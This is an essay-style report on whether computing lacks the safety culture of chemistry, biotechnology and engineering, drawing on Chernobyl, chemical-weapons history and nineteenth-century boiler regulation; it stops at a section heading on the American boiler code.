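# Safety culture in computing compared with chemistry, biotechnology and engineering

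## What safety culture means and who is being compared

Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that determine how much attention an organisation or profession gives to preventing harm. A common complaint is that computing has very little of it, and that software developers treat safety as other people's business, while chemists, biologists and engineers have spent decades under safety committees, inspectors and codes of practice. Yonatan Zunger, a physicist who moved into computer science, argued in The Boston Globe's *Computer science faces an ethics crisis* (2018) that chemistry had its reckoning with dynamite and poison gas, and physics with the atomic bomb, but computer science has yet to face serious consequences for its work.

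The complaint bundles together four claims:

- Software developers think safety does not apply to them.
- Chemistry and biotechnology have long had safety institutions.
- The difference between the fields is one of culture, and not just of law, money or the kind of thing each field makes.
- Culture changes how much harm people do.

Some of these four claims could be true and others false. Perhaps chemists are careful because inspectors and insurers check on them, and programmers would be just as careful under the same inspectors. Or developers may be as indifferent as their critics say, but their indifference may have little effect on how many people get hurt. The link between culture and harm is the least settled of the four. Steijn (2024), writing in a Dutch journal of occupational safety, concludes that there is no definitive scientific answer on whether the link exists.

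### A term from Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine tested how long the turbines would keep the cooling pumps running after a loss of electricity. The test required them to switch off some safety systems. It went wrong, and when they tried to shut the reactor down, they caused its power to surge. Later that year, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel advising the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), traced the accident to the "human element" and called for a "nuclear safety culture". Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017) point out in *Safety Culture* that the panel hardly explained what this meant. Its report focused on violations of procedure, so a reader could easily take the phrase to mean following procedures.

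The panel defined safety culture five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant get "the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers organisations as well as individuals because managers provide duties, training, money and audits, and staff respond to what managers provide. It also makes the attention required proportional to the danger, which matters for the later comparison with people who write shopping apps. The panel thought it was not enough to follow good practice mechanically. Before a task, workers should also ask what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. The panel expected every organisation to say it already did all this, so it added an appendix of questions for organisations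 to ask themselves.

In 1992 the panel revised its account of Chernobyl. The chief engineer had approved some of the supposed violations, and other dangerous actions had violated no procedure because none existed. The panel still blamed poor safety culture, but it widened the diagnosis. In the passage that Guldenmund (2006) quotes, the deficiency extends beyond the plant to the Soviet bodies that designed, operated and regulated reactors. Within six years, the panel had used the term to explain the accident first by disobedient operators and then by an unstable design and the institutions behind it. Critics now object to the term in large part because it can cover such different explanations.

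In *Talking about safety and culture*, the sociologist Susan Silbey counted more than 2,250 articles that used the term "safety culture" between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 references in the decade before. Investigators also used the term to explain oil-industry disasters. A US National Academies report on offshore drilling traces such explanations from the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988 to the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010.

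The "overriding priority" standard is hard to apply outside nuclear power. Hopkins (2018), in *The Use and Abuse of "Culture"*, observes that very few organisations meet it, so very few have a safety culture under the 1991 wording. Yet most people who use the term assume that every organisation has a safety culture, good or bad. Only this neutral sense is much use for comparing professions.

### Climate, rules, law and conscience

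Safety climate is what members of a workforce say, usually in a questionnaire, about how seriously the people around them take safety. It is easier to measure than safety culture, but it can mislead. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* describes an international survey in which 86% of about 2,400 scientists called their laboratories safe places to work, although just under half had suffered an injury. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) gives the example of an offshore platform that came close to catastrophe within months of rather good questionnaire results.

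Written rules differ from habits that a group itself enforces. Hopkins's university has signs telling cyclists to dismount, but nobody does, and nothing happens to them. Some companies have a rule that people must hold the handrail on the stairs, and anyone who doesn't gets at least a disapproving look from colleagues.

Law is a more distant influence on safety culture. The 1991 definition came with the remark that legislation sets the national basis for safety culture, and Hopkins uses seat belts to show how this can work. Few drivers wore them until governments made them compulsory and fined people, after which most drivers came to think they were a good idea. But a law can also substitute for a safety culture. The IAEA's *Developing Safety Culture in Nuclear Activities* (1998) describes three stages of development, and in the lowest an organisation treats safety purely as an external requirement.

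Individual ethics is the easiest of these to confuse with culture because both involve attitudes, but culture belongs to a group. Hopkins notes that the same person may be careful at a refinery and reckless with a motorcycle club at the weekend, because the two groups expect different things. A profession full of decent people can therefore have a weak safety culture if nobody in it habitually asks what could go wrong.

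### One incident, three kinds of safety

Suppose a graduate student is working alone at night in a university laboratory, making ten times the usual quantity of a toxic and unstable compound. Some of it splashes on her wrist and burns her. While she is at the sink, the cooling fails, the vessel bursts, and vapour spreads down the corridor and into the street. A week later a stock check shows that a bottle of the compound is missing, and the police find that a colleague took it to poison somebody.

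The burn is a matter of occupational safety, which deals with everyday injuries to workers. Longer gloves would have prevented it. The burst vessel is a small version of the accidents that process safety aims to prevent, which are rare, large releases, fires or explosions in plants that handle dangerous substances. Preventing them takes measures such as heat calculations, a limit on batch size and a second cooling system rather than gloves. If the vessel had held a virus, its escape would have been a failure of biosafety. The theft is misuse, meaning deliberate harm, and the defences against it are locks, inventories and knowing who has the keys. The compound may also have a legitimate use in medicine, and specialists call things that can be used for both good and harm "dual use".

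Whether one culture can cover all of these is an open question. The IAEA said in its 1998 guide that safety culture covers personal as well as nuclear safety, because the same beliefs and attitudes lie behind both. Reiman and Rollenhagen doubt this, and suggest that an organisation may have partly separate cultures for occupational, process, environmental and product safety. Laboratory work supports their view, at least for misuse, because a group that wears goggles and calculates heat loads has no particular reason to keep count of its chemicals.

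Software fits these headings unevenly. Occupational safety barely applies, because programmers are seldom injured by their work. A software company's staff injury rate would be much lower than that of a chemical works, but it would not measure harm to the patients, passengers or account holders who depend on the software. In *A Fire Code for Software?*, a 2018 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Uma Ferrell of MITRE, a US research organisation, gave this distance from the effects of the software as one reason the industry lags. Ferrell said that the product is less obvious than a physical one and that, in some industries, the software is cut off from the setting in which it will run. Misuse applies fully to software, because a program that finds security holes is as useful to an attacker as to the system's owner.

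### Which computing, and which chemistry?

"Computing" covers at least four groups. Academic computer scientists do research and teach. Working programmers write software for banks, shops, phones and offices. A more specialised group writes safety-critical software, such as that used in aircraft or medical devices, where a failure can directly injure or kill people. AI researchers, in universities and companies, build systems that other people will use in ways the builders may not foresee. This report compares these groups with industrial chemists, university chemists, life scientists and licensed engineers. Licensed engineers have legal permission to practise or to sign off work, and they can lose it.

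The choice of whom to compare can determine the result. Computing looks careless if a shopping-app developer is compared with a licensed bridge engineer. But chemistry looks worse than computing if the comparison is between developers of flight-control software and a university chemistry group, where the National Academies' *Safe Science* (2014) found that funding and publications often take priority in decisions about advancement. Neither comparison is evidence about whole fields, because each matches a part of one field that outsiders watch closely with a part of another that they mostly leave alone.

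People who work on safety-critical software disagree about this. Ferrell had written on the list that the culture in such software is "way behind". Alvery Grazebrook of Airbus (2018) objected that this is true of some industries and plainly false of others, and that safety-critical software is not one discipline with one culture. Ferrell agreed that some parts are more mature but maintained that the industry in general is behind. Another member of the list, quoted in *Safety Culture redux* (Banks, 2018), wrote that most "computer scientists" are merely programmers whose required training covers neither safety nor security. Computing had a safety literature long before this exchange. The survey *Software safety* (1986) came out in the year of the Chernobyl accident, but it was about computers that control dangerous processes, which most programmers never work on.

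Under the 1991 definition, attention to safety should be proportionate, so someone who writes a photo filter and never thinks about death is giving safety roughly the attention it warrants. Low concern is evidence of a weak culture only where the hazard is real. A fair comparison therefore matches groups by the harm they could do to other people. It compares safety-critical programmers with licensed engineers and industrial chemists, and academic computer scientists with university chemists. For AI researchers, the nearest match may be life scientists, who also do open-ended research that can go wrong by accident or through misuse. The match is rough because an organism, unlike most software, can spread without anyone's help.

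### Does "culture" explain anything?

In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators wrote of a culture of "casual compliance" there. Hopkins thinks the phrase is useful as a description because it connects behaviour that might otherwise look unrelated. As an explanation it is circular, since it amounts to saying that a worker skipped the rule because people there skipped rules. Worse, calling culture the root cause tends to end the inquiry before it covers incentives, supervision and badly written procedures. Hopkins's own example is a fatal rail accident near Sydney in 1999. The railway had a culture of punctuality that encouraged drivers to speed, and identifiable practices supported that culture. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, and drivers who ran late faced sanctions. Hopkins would drop the term "safety culture" and ask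 instead what priority an organisation gives to safety.

Another critic, Silbey (2009), argues in *Taming Prometheus* that talk of safety culture tends to place responsibility on the workers with the least authority and hides conflicts of interest between them and the people in charge. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that it can become an excuse for not fixing a bad design. Both objections apply to computing, where lecturing developers about their attitudes costs a company less than delaying a release. Myers, Nyce and Dekker (2014) argue that the concept has grown so broad that it has lost much of its use as a tool of analysis. Although there is no agreed definition of a good safety culture, Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell report in *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture* that regulators in North American construction increasingly want firms to demonstrate one before they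 may operate.

The best reply to the charge that cultural explanations are circular is an example of one that could have been proved wrong. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed after a night of freezing weather. The official inquiry found broken rules and managers who let cost and schedule override safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan re-examined the evidence and, according to Reiman and Rollenhagen, concluded that staff had broken no rules. In her account, they had accepted one small anomaly after another over several years until warning signs seemed routine, a process she named the normalisation of deviance. The two accounts differ on what people did and believed, so records and interviews can help to decide between them. The remedies differ too, since stricter enforcement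 does little where everyone already follows the rules.

National culture does not easily explain the Fukushima nuclear disaster, which followed Japan's 2011 tsunami. The chairman of the inquiry blamed ingrained habits of Japanese culture, such as obedience and reluctance to question authority, but the Onagawa plant, also Japanese and closer to the earthquake, shut down safely. Its owners had expected tsunamis of about 3 metres but built on ground 14.8 metres high, which kept out a wave that reached 14.3 metres. Reiman and Rollenhagen think Onagawa's survival arguably owed much to a strong safety culture in the company, including a vice president who pressed hard for precautions. They may be right, but the evidence for that culture is largely the same decisions it is supposed to explain.

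### Can a profession have one?

Most of this literature is about organisations, whose managers can change budgets and reporting lines, but programmers as a whole have no common management. The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein holds that culture is a property of people who interact with one another, and most of the world's programmers will never interact. Hopkins is more permissive and accepts that any group can have a culture, provided the speaker says which group.

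There is some evidence that a profession can have its own safety culture. Reiman and Rollenhagen cite research, part of it in nuclear power plants, in which subcultures divided by type of work rather than by unit. *Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey, 2019) describes the closest thing to an experiment, at an American university it calls "Eastern". Federal environmental inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations in the university's laboratories, nearly all of them minor, and in 2001 the university agreed to set up a single safety system for all departments. The chemists and biologists handled similar risks, and both groups ended up complying. But the chemists, with some exceptions, treated the new requirements as part of doing chemistry, while the biologists treated them as another outside constraint to hand to somebody else.

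Silbey attributes the difference partly to history, since chemists have been building laboratories to protect against fumes and fire for centuries, while molecular biology is young. But Silbey also observed that the biology laboratories normally had permanent managers and technicians, while the chemistry laboratories rarely had any permanent staff. Biologists may have delegated safety because they had someone to delegate it to. Evidence from one university cannot separate the two explanations, and anyone who says that programmers as a profession neglect safety faces the same difficulty. Programmers who move from a games studio to an aircraft manufacturer would offer a useful test, because they would keep their old habits if the culture belonged to the profession and soon work like their new colleagues if it belonged to the employer.

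## The view that computing has not yet faced the consequences of its work

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from about 50 million Facebook accounts to build psychological profiles of voters. Yonatan Zunger, a former senior engineer at Google, responded in a series of tweets, which *Will computer science have an ethical reckoning?* reproduces. He compared computing with chemistry and physics, and wrote that computer science is a field that "hasn't yet encountered consequences".

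Zunger thinks a shock like poison gas or the atomic bomb gives people in a field the habit of considering the worst that could come of their work, but leaves them to decide what to do about it. Before these shocks, chemists and physicists mostly saw the good they might bring, such as new dyes, materials and sources of energy. Afterwards, physics students met the darker uses of their subject in their first days at university, if not before, and argued about them in corridors and late at night. Physicists did not end up agreeing. J. Robert Oppenheimer hated the bomb and Edward Teller loved it, and Zunger thinks both had very real reasons. He thinks young software engineers, whom he compared to "kids in a toy shop full of loaded AK-47's", do not have this habit of considering the worst and regard ethics as somebody else's speciality.

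Within days Zunger published a fuller version in The Boston Globe, with proposals. Reliability specialists at software companies already ask routinely what could go wrong with the machines, and he wanted engineers to ask the same about harm to people. The Facebook tool that Cambridge Analytica exploited had alarmed many engineers since its launch in 2010, and he doubted that Facebook would have released it if safety had come first. He thought safety standards should vary between programs, as they do between a tent and a skyscraper. He also wanted codes of ethics with real penalties, partly to protect engineers. If cheating ends careers, an employer who sacks one engineer for refusing to cheat will struggle to find another who will agree.

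### Testimony from a drug-discovery company

Some of the best evidence for Zunger's view is an admission by scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company that uses machine learning to look for new medicines. In a 2022 journal article, Fabio Urbina and his colleagues wrote that they had some idea that people worried about the security of germs and poisons, but thought such worries "did not relate to us; we primarily operate in a virtual setting". Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think about misuse. Then a Swiss government laboratory that runs conferences on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to give a talk on how people might misuse software like its own. While preparing the talk, they found that their software could be misused.

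Urbina and his colleagues wrote that they had overlooked misuse partly because nobody had trained them to consider it, and that "it is not even required for machine learning research". Urbina told The Verge that people who start working in chemistry learn about its misuse and become partly responsible for avoiding it, whereas in machine learning "there's nothing of the sort".

*Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) recommended that scientific conferences discuss misuse and that researchers describe the wider effects of their work when applying to funders and review boards. Under its proposals, developers would let the public use their models online but release code and data only on request, and there would be a hotline for reporting anyone who works on toxic molecules for non-medical ends. Universities would do more to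 teach ethics to science students, especially those in computing, early in their careers. Companies would agree on a code of conduct modelled on the guidelines that chemists drew up in The Hague in 2015.

Von Csefalvay (2022) did not share their alarm, and in *A different shade of grey* called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many chemical weapons already exist. This objection concerns the size of the danger and does not address the admission that the software's makers had never asked about it.

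It is less clear what the admission proves about computing. The company's scientists had spent decades on drug discovery and built models to predict which substances are poisonous, so they were closer to chemistry than almost anyone else in machine learning. If chemists' caution came with the subject matter, they should have had it. They explained its absence by saying that they worked on screens. Distance from anything physical may matter more than discipline, in which case a chemist who left lab work for a computer would lose the habit too. The admission also comes from only one company, whose scientists said they did not know how many of the hundreds of similar firms had thought about misuse.

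### The argument in steps

Zunger's case, with Urbina's testimony added, comes to this:

1. A disaster changes the field that caused it.
2. The change reaches students, so later members of the field learn to imagine harm.
3. Computing has had no such disaster.
4. So people in computing lack the habit.

Zunger wrote in his tweets that biology had long frightened him because it had not had its moment of reckoning. After readers objected, he soon conceded in a postscript that many fields of biology had been through reckonings, over eugenics for example, and that civil engineering had too, after the bridge collapses of the late nineteenth century. The concession makes computing look more isolated, which suits his argument. But it also shows that finding a disaster in a field's past is easier than establishing whether it changed the field, and Zunger admitted that he did not know chemistry's stories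 as well as those of physics.

Computing has also had disasters. Zunger's own newspaper article mentions the Therac-25, a misprogrammed radiation therapy machine that killed three people, and IBM's role in the Holocaust. So his actual view is that computing has had disasters without a reckoning. This is more accurate, but it weakens the argument because it implies that a disaster alone does not change a field. A disaster is not always necessary either, since the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on precautions before anything had gone badly wrong.

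Computing may differ because it has no good way of passing lessons on. Quartz, taking up Zunger's argument, pointed out that coding is not a profession in the traditional sense and that many coders are self-taught. People who learned to program at home would not have heard a professor's stories about the bomb.

### What poison gas changed among chemists

Chemistry is a good test of the idea that disasters change fields, because nobody disputes the disaster or chemists' part in it. In April 1915, German forces released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium, in the first large-scale gas attack. The chemist Fritz Haber ran Germany's gas programme and regarded his war work as a duty. He had earlier discovered the method of making ammonia that the modern fertiliser industry relies on.

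Zunger dates the reckoning from the suicide of Haber's wife, the chemist Clara Immerwahr, on the night before Haber left for the Eastern Front. Many people believe she died in protest. The German Chemical Society's *Biography of Clara Immerwahr* says she publicly called poison gas a "perversion of science". But UniCat's *What is the origin of the myth of Clara Immerwahr?* traces those words to a 1967 biography of Haber that gives no source for them, and most of the evidence suggests that she suffered from depression linked to an unhappy marriage. Haber still went to the front, and he received the 1918 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the ammonia process.

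American chemists first responded to gas warfare by taking part in it. By the end of May 1917, less than two months after the United States entered the war, the government had 118 chemists from universities, companies and federal agencies working on gas. In June 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war, and within seven weeks the council of the American Chemical Society passed a resolution opposing it. Auckland Star's *Poison in War* (1925) reported that over a thousand of the society's members in Los Angeles had declared the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety. They argued that gas was more humane than the "old butchery", and that ratifying the protocol would hamper defence research.

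The claim that gas was humane had some support at the time. According to British army statistics, which historians now dispute, only about 3% of gas casualties died. But the chemists also had an interest in the matter, because at least 500 of the society's members had served in the army's wartime gas service, and peace threatened that service's future. The society lobbied every senator, and in December 1926 the State Department withdrew the protocol from the Senate without a vote.

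By Zunger's standard this might still count as a reckoning. The American chemists had certainly thought about what gas does, and if Teller could face up to the bomb and still be enthusiastic about it, they could do the same with gas. But Zunger also wrote that after these events everyone became "painfully aware" of how others could turn their work against their hopes, and the Los Angeles resolution expresses little pain.

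The society reversed its position in September 1970, forty-five years later, following the government. President Richard Nixon had just asked the Senate to ratify the protocol, and the text quoted by Alan Nixon, the society's president, supports "the recent action of the President" (Nixon, 1973). Three years later the society went further than the government. The administration held that the protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides in war, but the society's board voted, with one dissent, for ratification without any such exception. Price (1974), a past president of the society, urged the Senate to do the same, and the United States ratified in January 1975. The society had also planned a symposium on chemical and biological weapons for its spring 1974 meeting, again in Los Angeles. American chemists' views had plainly changed by then, but the change came long after Ypres, and the quarrel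 over herbicides came out of the Vietnam War.

Governments went much further in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the convention. Governments had destroyed every declared stockpile by 2023, according to *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (OPCW, 2025). Diplomats and inspectors deserve most of the credit for this great success, and it is not evidence of what ordinary chemists think about.

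Efforts to teach chemists about the ban on chemical weapons started late. OPCW's *Education and Engagement* (2014) dates the organisation's first project on professional ethics to 2001. In 2002, 87 years after the gas attack at Ypres, a workshop in Norway suggested that schools and universities might "in due course" teach chemistry students about the ban, as they had begun to teach about the environment and the ethics of genetics. Chemistry teachers had a respectable reason to hesitate. *A Joint OPCW–IUPAC Project on Education and Outreach Regarding Chemical Weapons* recounts that the education committee of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) worried that lessons in favour of the ban might accidentally spread knowledge of the weapons.

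Chemists had many codes of conduct, but few dealt with misuse. Amir Imani of the OPCW analysed 63 of the codes relevant to chemistry for its *Report of the Workshop on Guidelines for the practice of Chemistry* (2015). Seven mentioned the misuse of chemicals and three mentioned weapons. The seven came from bodies such as IUPAC, the United Nations Environment Programme and a German research funder, and none came from a national chemical society. Two of the three codes that mentioned weapons were German. The German Chemical Society's 1995 code, which was not in the sample, names chemical weapons specifically. Germany was the first country to use gas on a large scale, and perhaps the memory lasted longer there, but the 1995 code came eighty years later, which makes that hard to prove.

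The German government also started the Hague Ethical Guidelines, proposing in late 2014 that chemists should have ethical guidelines tied to the Chemical Weapons Convention. More than 30 scientists and chemistry professionals from over 20 countries wrote them at two OPCW workshops the next year. OPCW's *Report of the Second Workshop on Ethical Guidelines* (2015) includes the guidelines, which have nine short elements and fill about a page. Under the guidelines, chemists should use their science to benefit people and protect the environment. They should also know that some chemicals can serve as weapons, guard their materials against theft, report misuse and keep watch over the people they supervise.

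IUPAC then endorsed the guidelines at the OPCW's request. In 2016, the American Chemical Society brought 30 chemists from 18 countries to Kuala Lumpur to draft a global code based on them, Chemistry World reported. IUPAC has since produced guiding principles, which *Responsible chemistry for a changing world* places alongside the Hague guidelines and six other sets. At nearly every step from 1970 onwards, governments or the treaty body prompted the work and chemists wrote the text. The same is happening with artificial intelligence. The OPCW's director-general has asked its education advisers for help with the effects of AI on teaching and awareness-raising (OPCW, 2024).

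### Has the lesson reached chemistry students?

Counting words in codes may understate chemists' attention to ethics. The Hague drafters noted that a code can support the convention without mentioning it. According to Zunger, physicists and chemists rarely take ethics courses but absorb ethics from daily conversation, which a word count would miss. The chemists at the second Hague workshop similarly preferred to include ethics in ordinary teaching. An OPCW survey presented there found that only 49 of the world's top 100 universities for science and engineering offered undergraduates in those fields an ethics course, but this is weak evidence of how much ethics chemists learn.

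There is little evidence about what chemists know, which would be a more direct test. Engida (2016), in *Mainstreaming Multiple Uses of Chemicals in Chemistry Teacher Education Programs of Africa*, described giving an eight-question test to 52 school students, 5 teachers and 11 university lecturers in Ethiopia. The questions included whether chemists had played an influential role in chemical warfare and what the initials of the convention stand for. Most of the lecturers scored about 20%. Some questions were true-or-false and the rest multiple choice, so random guessing should have produced a higher score, which suggests either that the lecturers held firm misconceptions or that something was odd about the test. Engida chose people who were available and willing, so the results cannot be taken to represent chemists in Ethiopia or elsewhere. But in the online discussion that followed, Roy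 Jensen, a chemistry instructor, admitted that he had not thought or taught much about chemical weapons either.

The life sciences look no better, despite their history with eugenics. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) draws on research showing that practising life scientists in countries including the United Kingdom, the United States, Kenya and Ukraine were largely unaware that others could misuse their work.

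Urbina, by contrast, has the impression that chemists do learn about misuse. He may be right about the chemists he knows, particularly if the outreach of the past two decades has reached them. The evidence so far fits a slow, uneven change better than one that reaches every student. A proper comparison of the fields would require asking chemists and programmers the same questions about misuse.

### Weapons and accidents

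A more basic objection is that Zunger's main examples, apart from dynamite, are weapons, while the complaint about computing is largely about safety. The gas at Ypres worked as Haber wanted, and Zunger says that Cambridge Analytica's product "worked exactly as intended". A chemist who refuses all weapons work may still run a dangerous laboratory, and a well-managed plant could fill gas shells for years without a leak. Industrial chemists' safety rules are more likely to have come from explosions and leaks in their own industry than from anything that happened on a battlefield. So even if gas had transformed chemists' consciences in 1915, that would not explain why chemical plants have relief valves, or show whether programmers test their code properly.

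Zunger answers that preventing accidents and preventing misuse take the same act of imagination. He told software engineers to think "like safety engineers" and to count bad actors among the ways a system can fail. His newspaper article ends with three questions that cover both: how might people use a system, how might it fail, and how will it behave when it does? His answer has some merit, because anyone checking for accidents or misuse has to start by asking who could get hurt. The Hague guidelines also put safety and security under one heading.

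But Zunger's own example of good practice counts against his argument. He says reliability specialists anticipate computer failures with great rigour but do not go on to ask about the people affected. Similarly, chemists wrote dozens of codes of conduct that left out misuse. People can evidently imagine one kind of harm in detail for years without extending the habit to another, unless somebody teaches or requires them to.

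### Ethics or public policy

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said in a lecture that computing's troubles are "not an ethical crisis" and called for new laws instead (Kurp, 2019, *Tech industry woes blasted as 'failure in public policy'*). In his comparison with cars, as summarised by the Michael Dukakis Institute, the remedy for crashes is public policy that makes road safety a priority, not ethics training for drivers. The history of chemical weapons gives his view some support, because the treaties came before the ethical guidelines and the treaty body did much to bring about the guidelines.

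Vardi, in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, later withdrew his dismissal of the crisis and asked what employees of the big technology companies should do if their employers do not serve the public good. Chemistry also gives a reason not to leave everything to lawmakers, since a profession's views can affect which laws are possible. American chemists helped keep the United States out of the Geneva Protocol in 1926, but by 1974 they were lobbying for it to join.

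## The view that law, insurers and liability made engineering safe

Moshe Vardi's preference for laws over ethics lessons fits a familiar account of how engineering became safe. In this account, engineers started out no more conscientious than programmers. They took more care because governments, insurers and courts made careless work expensive, and most eventually came to believe in it, as drivers did with seat belts. If the account is right, inspectors and lawsuits would do more to make software safe than the kind of reckoning Yonatan Zunger wants.

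The usual example is steam boilers, which killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century. Britain and the United States tried different remedies, and death counts exist for some of the results. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson told this history in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), which the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society reprinted in its newsletter in 2021.

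Her story begins with James Watt, whose improvements made steam engines practical for industry. He ran his engines at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have given more power for less money, but Watt opposed it because he expected boilers to explode. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, rivals in England and America brought out high-pressure engines. Watt campaigned against them, which slowed their spread in England but did not stop it. He was right about the danger, although he also had a commercial interest in low-pressure engines. His failure supports the view that an engineer's conscience is not enough, because buyers wanted cheap power and less scrupulous engineers were ready to supply it.

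### Explosions on American rivers

High-pressure engines first became common on steamboats, with terrible results. Alabama passed a law requiring steamboat inspections in 1826, and several other states followed. But Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains that these laws did little because they covered only travel within each state.

In 1830 the steamboat Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to study why boilers burst. Historians regard this as the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 the researchers ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a common belief that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also proved that a boiler could burst without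 any sudden rise in pressure.

These findings spread slowly. Only 500 copies of the Institute's report were printed, apart from its publication in the Institute's journal. Thirty years later, according to Marten's *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, an English jury still blamed exploding gases for an accident in Leicester. Marten, the chief engineer of a boiler insurance company, thought the cause was an access hole that had weakened the shell.

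Congress passed its first boiler law in 1838, after an explosion on the Moselle near Cincinnati killed 151 people. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the law as rather toothless. Federal judges appointed inspectors to check each boiler twice a year, but the law gave the inspectors no criteria. Their only income was the $5 that a boat's owner paid for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Congress also tried liability. Courts were to presume negligence after an explosion, and crew members whose negligence killed people could face manslaughter charges. But few people sued, partly because many owners could not pay damages.

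The second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service at the government's expense. Inspectors licensed engineers and pilots, and each year they had to test every boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure itself could not exceed 110 psi. Boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it. Congress denied papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply. The law was stricter than the first on safety but more lenient on liability, because Congress dropped the presumption of negligence at the owners' urging.

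Langlois and colleagues estimated how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi and its tributaries, and used those distances to estimate how dangerous each mile was. The table shows averages of their yearly rates.

| Period | Federal law | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | None until 1838 | 3.4 | 28.6 |
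| 1839–1852 | 1838 law | 0.9 | 8.8 |
| 1853–1860 | 1852 law | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Travel was already becoming safer before either law, although both look effective here. After allowing for that trend and for the age and crowding of the boats, Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the 1838 law. The 1852 law had a clear effect, with the explosion rate over the next eight years averaging a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier trend. The difference between the actual and expected rates was largest in 1853 and had narrowed by 1860, as though the law had brought forward part of an improvement that was coming anyway.

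In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, one supporter claimed that not a single passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. Figures from Langlois and colleagues imply that explosions killed about ten people, including crew, on the western rivers in all of 1853, which was still the lowest rate in their series.

At about the same time, boats were also adopting better water gauges, stronger boiler ends and a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boiler at the dock, where most explosions happened. But when Langlois and colleagues reran their analysis as if the law had come in 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared. This makes it harder to attribute the original result to the new equipment alone. They nonetheless suggest that government research may have saved more lives than government inspection. In 1849, the Patent Office printed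 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's study, which could have spread its findings to many more people. Langlois and colleagues did not measure the effect of research separately, so this suggestion is a guess.

### Britain's private inspectors

Britain left factory boilers largely unregulated for most of the nineteenth century. Parliament passed safety laws for passenger ships and trains, but a manufacturer could put a boiler almost anywhere and run it as he liked. According to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, recorded deaths from explosions of stationary boilers rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and more boilers explain some of the rise, but deaths also grew faster than the horsepower of the engines in use.

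In January 1855 the engineer Sir William Fairbairn founded an association in Manchester through which boiler users would pay for their own inspectors. It had invited 635 steam users, and 271 joined. Fairbairn openly hoped to remove "any pretence for Government inspection" as well as to prevent explosions. The association only gave advice, and it lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Rival companies soon offered insurance along with inspection. The association objected that insurance would make boiler owners careless, but it was losing business, and in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

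Insurance gave inspectors a reason to be thorough, but not always a strong one. Some owners insured their boilers for perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake, the insurer sometimes did not inspect them. Owners also disliked stopping work to let an inspector look inside a boiler. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler but could not shut it down, and some owners kept using boilers that their insurers had rejected.

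In 1870 Henry Hiller of the National Boiler Insurance Company estimated that independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, under a fifth of those in use even on a low estimate of the total. Inspected boilers had good safety records, but their owners tended to look after their equipment anyway, so the records do not show how much the inspectors achieved.

The courts put little pressure on owners. Workers could rarely afford to sue, and an employer could usually defeat a claim by showing that a fellow worker had been negligent. A boiler-maker told a parliamentary committee in 1871 that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". The committee nevertheless rejected compulsory inspection, partly because it feared that boiler users would feel less responsible for safety. Its chairman belonged to the governing committee of Fairbairn's association,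 and insurers had lobbied members of Parliament against an earlier inspection bill. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided for official inquiries into explosions but did not require inspection.

By then deaths had been falling for more than a decade, although the number of boilers had grown greatly. Deaths averaged about 31 a year from 1882 to 1885, compared with 71 in the 1860s. Bartrip lists several possible reasons, including private inspection, better medical care, an 1880 law that made it easier to sue employers, and mild steel, which began to replace weaker wrought iron in 1865. He does not think private inspection ever brought explosions under control, because most owners could ignore it.

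Leveson reports that in 1905 boilers killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, and credits the high standards that Britain enforced in the late nineteenth century. The United States had only about twice as many people, so population alone cannot explain the difference. But most of the British improvement that Bartrip records came before the state enforced much in factories, and Parliament did not require regular examination of factory boilers until 1901. The British case is therefore better evidence for the role of insurers, engineers and better steel than for that of legislators, though nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

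### The American boiler code

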